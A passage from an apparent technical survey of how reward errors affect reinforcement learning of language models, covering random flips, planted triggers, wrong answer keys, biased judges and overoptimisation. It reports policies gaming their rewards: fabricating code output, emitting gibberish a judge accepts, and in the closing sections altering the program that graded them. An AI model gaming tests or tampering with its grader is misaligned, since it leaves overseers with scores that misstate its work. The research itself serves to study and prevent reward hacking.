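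The policy also collapsed much faster than the theory implies. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that, at the starting success rate, an index of −0.1 moves the policy about 7% as fast as an error-free checker does. In the experiment, the policy trained at that index lost nearly all its accuracy in the time the policy trained with an error-free checker gained 8 points. One likely reason is that the equation treats each prompt separately, while a real policy can learn a single habit that breaks its programs on every prompt. Rad and colleagues also suggest that responses may have grown longer as performance fell, causing more of them to be truncated. The training program gave truncated responses a reward of zero, which would have lowered the index further.

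Plesner and colleagues ran a larger test of whole-group flips, which invert the rewards of all rollouts for a prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, using 16 rollouts per prompt. The score below is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, including a small penalty for responses without a code block. It is averaged over the same two late checkpoints for every run, to avoid selecting each run's best checkpoint. The untrained model scored 0.487.

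| Chance of a flip | Runs | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Up to 20%, the average loss is below one point, but the intervals include losses of three or four points. They also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so a different set of problems could give a different answer.

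Flipping the rewards of whole groups at a 40% rate shrinks the average advantage to a fifth of its clean size, yet the policy still made about 79% of the clean run's gain. This is partly because the penalty for a missing code block stayed accurate at every flip rate. Many early responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so some of the gain probably came from learning to finish within the token limit. Plesner and colleagues can't separate this from the gain due to better programming.

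They then held the flip rate at 10% and varied which rewards were flipped together. The table shows final scores, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for all rollouts in a group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for all rollouts in a group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
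| All results for a single rollout | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| A single test result | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

For both models, errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected rollouts separately, as expected from the algebra of whole-group flips. Most conditions had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Other models and set-ups tolerate random errors less well. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, compared with 75.9% after clean training. The Llama-3.1-8B run that collapsed at 30% comes from the same study. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, which had a KL penalty and no clipping, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

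### Errors that depend on the response

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted reward errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. The task was decimal arithmetic with three to six terms per problem, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited problems of this kind, so no question appeared twice in training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps of 64 questions, with four rollouts per question. They then tested each model on 500 new questions, with 16 answers per question.

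| Planted error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *(untrained model)* | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
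| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The string `\[` opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, and both models used it often. When the checker rejected correct answers containing it, the policy stopped writing it and then learned arithmetic almost as well as in the clean run. Egashira and colleagues also tested a more extreme checker, which rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved. OLMo kept writing English and added repetitive words that caused the language detector to make errors.

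Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false negatives only delay learning. Qwen's accuracy at the end of training supports this. For OLMo, two of these errors left accuracy 9 and 13.5 points below clean training after 500 steps, so the conclusion assumes that longer training would close the gap. False negatives can also block learning altogether on one kind of question if the checker rejects every answer to it, whatever the answer's form, because the policy is then never rewarded for a correct answer.

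False positives did more harm. With the checker that accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, almost every rollout in a group earned a reward of 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled.

The two trigger words show that the same kind of error can have very different effects. When the reward favoured "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word and then worked through the sum as before, mostly correctly. When it favoured "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the output, because it could not run code. For the sum above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637.

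The plateau of 64.3% under "Certainly" may reflect less improvement in arithmetic than it appears to. Sampling the untrained Qwen model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, which makes it choose likely words more often, raises its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Training could therefore produce most of the gain just by making the model choose likely words more often.

### Predicting whether a trigger causes a plateau or a collapse

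To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. Collect all the responses $S_t$ that contain the trigger, compute the advantage $A^*$ that each would get from the clean checker, and take the average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

In a group of four with two correct responses, the clean advantages are +0.87 for the correct responses and −0.87 for the wrong ones. The trigger's conditional advantage in that group is +0.29 if it appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, and −0.29 if it appears in one correct response and both wrong ones. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

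They tested the idea on three-word phrases. From 10,240 responses by the untrained OLMo model, they picked phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of responses, and trained a separate policy for each of about 60, with that phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
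| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, whether common or rare, led to plateaus because the policy learned them along with correct working. The phrases in the last two rows have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but their outcomes were opposite. The rarer phrase disappeared before its reward could reinforce it, and the policy learned normally. The more common phrase became dominant, and the policy ended up repeating the instructions in its prompt without answering.

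In Moya and colleagues' single-prompt analysis, the tipping point comes when false positives make up half of accepted responses. OLMo started with about 16% correct answers, so "reason step by" would have accounted for roughly 40% of accepted responses and "let me verify" for less than 25%. The collapse therefore happened below the tipping point. But these percentages are averages over easy and hard questions. On questions that OLMo almost never solved, nearly every accepted response must have been a false positive, and a phrase reinforced on those questions also spreads to easier ones.

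The initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted approximate answers by accepting errors on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was lower. The policy probably learned from the one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

A trigger's effect depends heavily on how reliably it works. When the checker accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, learning was very slow but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen run began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all. A correct answer always earned the reward, so its expected reward was twice that of a "python" answer.

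The researchers also tried using the clean checker on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one in two. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct working.

The pattern held across three random seeds, in 250-step runs with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3, and with two other training algorithms. It changed when training started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which shows that the harm a checker does can depend on the policy being trained. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger did no harm. But accepting approximate answers made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%.

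### Wrong answer keys

A wrong reference answer is another kind of error. The checker works correctly but compares every response to the question with the wrong answer throughout training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case because earlier work had suggested that such errors hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the reference answers to maths problems with wrong ones written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained the same model on them. They reported that its MATH-500 accuracy came within 5 points of the accuracy it reached when trained on correct answers.

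Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original dataset listed only one, and in other cases the matching program had missed an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers, ran a symbolic comparison, had GPT-5 judge the remaining keys, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. A final manual check of 100 of these keys found none that were correct, which suggests that less than about 3% of the remaining keys are correct.

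They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned-up wrong keys. Accuracy was lower than with correct keys by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME contest problems and 8.5 points on AMC contest problems. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

A policy trained only on wrong answer keys still scored higher than the untrained model when each got one attempt per problem. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a LaTeX box, which suggests that the improvement came from formatting. When each got several attempts, the policy trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

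Entirely wrong keys did less damage than Rad and colleagues' slightly negative index, even though wrong keys can give a much lower index. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the particular wrong answer in the key 40% of the time. The checker then rejects all correct answers and accepts 57% of wrong ones, an index of −0.57. But it rewards only one specific wrong answer per question, and learning that answer does little to harm performance on other questions. In Rad and colleagues' run, any program that failed its tests had a better chance of a reward than a working one, so any habit that breaks programs raised the chance of reward across problems.

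Zhu and Kang also tried answer keys unrelated to the question, such as random whole numbers. No sensible reasoning leads to such answers, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and Cai and colleagues' forward correction. All five performed about the same as ordinary GRPO with the wrong keys, ending 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. The forward correction failed even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate, because it adjusts all questions in the same way. Half the questions need no adjustment and the other half need a reversal, and the overall error rate can't be used to tell them apart.

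Zhu and Kang's last experiment removes natural errors instead of planting artificial ones. The task was to translate questions into SQL database queries, with 600 training examples from the public dataset BIRD. They corrected 372 of the examples by hand, and a second person checked each correction. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions and tested them on a benchmark that others had already corrected. Training on the original examples led to accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. Each model went through the 600 examples ten times, so it was trained on the same wrong answer key in every pass, whereas a random flip would usually have changed from one pass to the next.

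### Gains from random rewards

In one experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random, regardless of content. The MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under true rewards. They stress that random rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

A reward that doesn't depend on the response should produce no learning on average, because every rollout in a group has the same expected advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so each expected advantage is zero. This remains true after dividing by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation can't be the source of the gain.

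Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Suppose the ratio of new to old probability is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.28. A word with an old probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because a probability of 1 is a ratio of only 1.11, but it reaches the lower limit at 0.72. A word with an old probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, at 0.128 and 0.08. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel for the likely word, because clipping removes some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, and training drifts towards what the model already tends to do.

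Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code when reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, the share of responses with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it. Code-style reasoning evidently helps this model on these problems, so training that increases it looks like learning. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, the same habit ruined both models' performance.

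Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model on random rewards with four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip, left accuracy flat on random rewards and raised it only on true ones. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO, which takes its clipping from PPO, both changed accuracy considerably on random rewards. GRPO raised it under one random seed and lowered it under another. The researchers also set up a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. These results support the clipping explanation, but the drift doesn't reliably improve a model, since accuracy fell under one seed.

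Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares coin-flip rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for the model's most popular wrong answer. As Gupta and Joshi summarise its results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model can't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers through which spurious rewards make the model recall memorised answers. It is weaker evidence of contamination because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen with ordinary learning.

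*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It concludes that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, and that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy's output less varied. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family and links them to the model's initial strength. Reducing variety helps a strong model because its most likely answer is often right, but it makes a weak model more consistently wrong.

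These explanations are partly compatible. Clipping or falling variety could change how the model answers, and memorised answers or a strong starting model could explain why that change improves its scores. Prompt format may also contribute. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that this model scores 12 points lower with the Qwen template than without it, and almost any training might recover those points. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

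Qwen2.5-Math's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release. Rad and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on code from uninformative rewards, although they used clipping. A good MATH-500 score from Qwen2.5-Math after training on bad rewards is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates bad rewards without a comparison with random or format-only rewards.

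### Biases planted in judges and preference data

In theory, randomly flipping preference labels has a fairly mild effect on a learned reward. If a tenth of the labels are reversed, a Bradley-Terry model with enough data shrinks a score gap of 1 to about 0.78 and a gap of 3 to about 1.8, but the ranking stays the same. Experiments with learned rewards have concentrated on biases that push scores in a particular direction.

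Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge with a known bias out of two judges. One scores the response against a rubric. The other only detects a chosen feature, and the training reward is

$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each feature separately, once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds.

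The policy exploited six of the eight planted biases, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It never exploited the other two, blessings in instruction following and layout in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced them in those tasks.

The timing of exploitation didn't depend on the feature alone. The policy exploited the favoured words from step 116 in instruction following but only from step 460 on health questions. Wang and colleagues explain this difference by how often the feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps. They measured this with an *odds ratio*, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses and below 1 if it is less common. For the favoured words it was 1.09 in instruction following and 0.57 on health questions. Of the six exploited biases, the policy was exploiting the three with ratios above 0.9 by step 116 and began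 exploiting the other three after step 300. This resembles the role of conditional advantage in the arithmetic task, although six single runs can show only a tendency.

Exploiting the planted biases lowered performance. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On the instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Scores on a general chat benchmark often did not decline. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge model used in that benchmark rewards some of the same features.

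A planted flaw may also have no effect if the policy rarely triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a judge built to accept every answer that isn't in a LaTeX box. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. Another, which the researchers had not primed with the behaviour, produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 rollouts and never exploited the flaw in 300 steps.

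Bias can enter preference data even when the labeller makes no mistake. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) trained a policy to write its better answers with a particular bias and its worse ones without it whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt by quality. Its preferences were reasonable, but they favoured the biased answers, and a reward model cannot separate bias from quality using such data. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the bias appeared in nearly all responses. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, had the same result. Choosing the best of several responses, a weaker form of optimisation, only tripled the rate of bias. The policy's win rate rose along with the bias, so a developer who measured only quality would have seen an improvement.

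### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues titled their paper *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi explain the disagreement by the type of error. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys that matched the model's mistakes.

At similar error rates, however, the measured losses differ less than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' policy lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 when half the keys were wrong. At 50%, random flips are more harmful than wrong keys because they leave no usable signal about correctness on any question, whereas a dataset with half its keys wrong still gives correct rewards on the other half. "Destructive" refers to a loss of up to 10 points when no keys were correct,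 and "good enough" refers to flip rates of 30% or less.

What a developer can do about an error depends on its kind. Under random flips, correct answers to every question still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so longer training recovers at least part of the loss. With a wrong answer key, longer training further reinforces the wrong answer, and only correcting the key helps. An exploitable false positive is worse than either, because its rate can rise as the model learns to exploit it. The "python" checker and a checker with 5% random false positives could look the same in an audit of the untrained model's answers, but training with the "python" checker would end near zero, while training with the other would end near the clean result.

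### From planted errors to natural ones

Experiments with planted errors show what happens once a policy meets a given flaw, but they provide little evidence of how often natural graders have such flaws. The phrases in Egashira and colleagues' comparison occurred in at least 5% of the untrained model's responses and triggered the checker's error every time. A natural trigger may occur once in 10,000 responses and work half the time. In these experiments, rarity and unreliability both protected the policy. But the longest runs lasted 500 steps and produced 128,000 responses, and longer training would give a rare trigger more chances to appear.

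Researchers also usually plant one error at a time, but a real grader has many, and their effects don't simply add up. Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejects English with the reward for "Certainly", with the rejection taking precedence when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, where "Certainly" no longer came up, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had made it do so.

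These experiments need a trusted checker, which restricts the choice of task. Such checkers exist for arithmetic, contest maths and short programs, but not for the open-ended tasks where developers most need learned rewards. Wang and colleagues take their "clean" score from another language model, which may have biases that their experiment can't detect. The range of policies is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

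## Training runs in which the reward's errors change with the policy

Unless researchers planted the errors themselves, they have no error-free score to compare the reward with. They therefore choose a stand-in for the true reward, such as a larger reward model, a stronger judge or a set of executed tests. They keep it out of training and score the policy with both rewards throughout the run. The sign of overoptimisation is that the training reward keeps rising while the stand-in score falls.

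### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the best-known curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO and no KL penalty or by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

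To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is 0 for identical policies and grows as their output probabilities separate. With $d$ for its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score, using separate constants for each method:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Under reinforcement learning the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, then declines slowly and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Best-of-$n$ loses its gains sooner, at four times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$.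 The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while a single $\alpha$ fitted all the reinforcement learning runs. The KL divergence at the peak grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest improvement in the reward model can increase it greatly. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ from 3 to 4, for example, multiplies it by 7.4. Training the proxies on more labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat chance. Despite their difference in size, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

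Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It changed how far the policy moved along the curve without changing the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The fall in the gold score after its peak also implies that the proxy's errors either favour particular responses or have a distribution very different from the normal. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold scores were also normal, luck would account for part of a high proxy score. If the gold scores and the noise had equal variances, responses scoring 2 points above average on the proxy would average 1 point above average on the gold model. Optimisation would then raise the gold score half as much as the proxy score, but would never lower it.

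The gold model is also a learned reward model, from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies. If it shares their biases, humans would judge the policy to be getting worse before the gold score starts to fall.

### More data and other training methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods have no separate reward model, but the quality of the models they train follows the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

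Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

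$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit arises because the policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are suitable, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, so a developer should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The limit rises slowly as data is added. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises it by 37% if $p = 1$ and by 84% if $p = 0.01$.

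Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and clearly not with $M$ or $\sqrt M$, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The trend held when they sampled the labels with Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed a third of them.

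The theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a label on one response carries no information about any other. This is a severe assumption, because a real reward model generalises. The experiments also used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of stored responses instead of reinforcement learning. They used the gold model to find each peak, so a developer without one wouldn't know where to stop.

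### Rules and judges in the same set-up

Overoptimisation can also occur when the reward comes from an answer checker. Huang and colleagues, whose audit of maths checkers appears above, also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on one set of maths problems, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. One run used the Hugging Face rules. The others used hybrid checkers, in which a small language model re-examined every answer that the rules had rejected. One hybrid used an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used a version of it that the researchers had fine-tuned for checking answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training questions as a stand-in for the true reward.

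| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks, best checkpoint | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0% | – |
| Rules | 55.0% | stays close |
| Rules, then off-the-shelf model | 57.3% | stays close |
| Rules, then fine-tuned model | 55.6% | leaves them near step 450 |

The off-the-shelf hybrid did better because it recovered correct answers that the rules had missed, but training took 26% longer. On general science questions, where the rules miss about half of the correct answers, the hybrid's lead grew to 3.6 points.

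Accuracy collapsed in the run that used the fine-tuned model, although the model's audit results had suggested it would do even better. Fine-tuning had raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on stored answers that the rules had rejected. But the training reward jumped near step 450, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The rules correctly rejected these responses, but the fine-tuned model then accepted them. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse.

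It is less clear why only one of the two models failed. When Huang and colleagues tested both directly on such tricks, the off-the-shelf model accepted empty symbols 24% of the time and the fine-tuned one 30%. They suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf model, but chance could also explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with the same judge and task collapsed under five of ten random seeds, mostly into empty outputs that took hold within about 170 steps. A single run without collapse is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

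A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning resisted manipulation better. When one such model supplied the reward, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. Robustness doesn't guarantee a large gain, however. Gupta and Joshi report that judges of this family were far more accurate than a rule-based checker on stored answers, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

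### Two judges that predict test results

For code, running the tests gives a more trustworthy comparison than GPT-4o does. Besides adding random flips, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with judges in place of the test program. Each judge read the policy's code and each test and predicted, without running anything, whether the code would pass. The scores below come from running the tests on the validation problems, where the untrained model scores 0.487.

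| Reward during training | Runs | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller judge, the true score peaked at step 39 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. This is the pattern of overoptimisation, although the judge's scores are for training problems and the true scores come from tests on validation problems.

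Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results in their own policy's outputs, but the smaller one had lower precision. Plesner and colleagues do not conclude from this that false positives caused the damage, because each judge graded a different policy, and a judge with constant error rates has lower precision on a worse policy.

Deliberately inverting the rewards of 40% of groups at random left the policy with an average late score of 0.806. Training with the small judge led to a much lower score, even though the judge recognised nearly all correct results. Unlike the random inversions, its errors presumably favoured some kinds of wrong program over others. The size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one seed and it is not entirely clear how these runs scored responses without code.

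### How a fixed reward loses accuracy

A frozen reward can lose accuracy when the policy begins to write different text. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) demonstrates this with a policy that picks points on a plane. A tiny network learned the reward from comparisons of points near the policy's starting position. As the policy moved away, the network ranked pairs of the policy's new choices less and less accurately, and the true reward rose and then fell.

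There are fewer measurements on language models, and some come from outside reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues measured the rule-based checker in the table below, and the other figures come from studies that Gupta and Joshi cite.

| Reward | Measured change | Measured during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge with medical rubrics | Wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria | Yes |
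| Majority vote among the policy's own answers | Accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps | Yes |
| Judge without reference answers | Rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, 17% from a strong one | No |
| Rule-based maths checker | Recall lower for stronger models, averaging 92% for the two strongest | No |
| Unit tests with gaps | False positives did not grow over 800 steps | Yes |

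The rubric figure is the share of *new* credits that were wrong, which is not quite an error rate. This share would rise even under a judge of constant quality once the policy ran out of real improvements. But it did not rise with a stronger judge, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that the weak judge misread. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have also lost accuracy during training. In one run with such a model, rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

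When rewards come from a majority vote, the reward function changes with the policy, because the training program takes the most common answer in a group of rollouts as correct and rewards every rollout that gives it. Suppose three of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are right, because the five scattered answers correctly get 0. In one study, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Training then makes the policy's answers more alike. Once all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, all eight rewards are wrong, and the training reward is at its maximum.

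The evidence of drift is weak for correctness checks that use a reference answer or a test suite. Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis, supported mainly by the experiment with the judge that had no reference answers. The finding that recall is lower on stronger models comes from comparing different models on stored answers, and strong models differ from weak ones in ways that a policy before and after training may not. A policy can also learn the form that a checker accepts, which would raise recall. In Huang and colleagues' run with only rule-based checks, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout, though an average can hide errors that offset one another.

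The most direct measurement comes from the unit tests in Zhang's MBPP study, and it shows no drift. Gaps in the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. A gap in one problem's tests rewards a mistake specific to that program, which is of little use on the next problem.

### Deterministic checks that policies learned to satisfy

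Some gaps between what a checker tests and what the task requires do carry over from one problem to the next. In several training runs, the checkers had no learned component and worked exactly as written, but they tested something slightly different from the task. These runs contradict the claim, made in an earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi quote, that verifiable rewards practically eliminate reward hacking because no policy can trick a compiler or a proof checker.

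In one benchmark of inductive reasoning, models must find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer reproduced the labels. Policies learned to list the labels case by case, which passes without any rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The training reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. A stricter check aimed at this shortcut kept the gap close to zero.

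Other environments let the policy alter the program that graded it. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to exploit this, and their true reward stopped improving. The researchers then trained six models to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to use the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. In a similar experiment, a small model eventually exploited the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Its early attempts at the exploit failed and became less frequent before the behaviour returned and succeeded, so a period of training with little exploitation doesn't prove that a loophole has closed.

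The planted "python" trigger worked the same way, in that one behaviour earned the reward on every prompt. Exploitation depends on whether such a behaviour exists and whether the policy finds it. More of these behaviours probably exist for a learned reward than for a fixed rule, because a learned reward's score depends on the whole text. But a loose specification is enough to create one even in a checker that applies its rule without error.

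### Fresh labels and reweighted old ones

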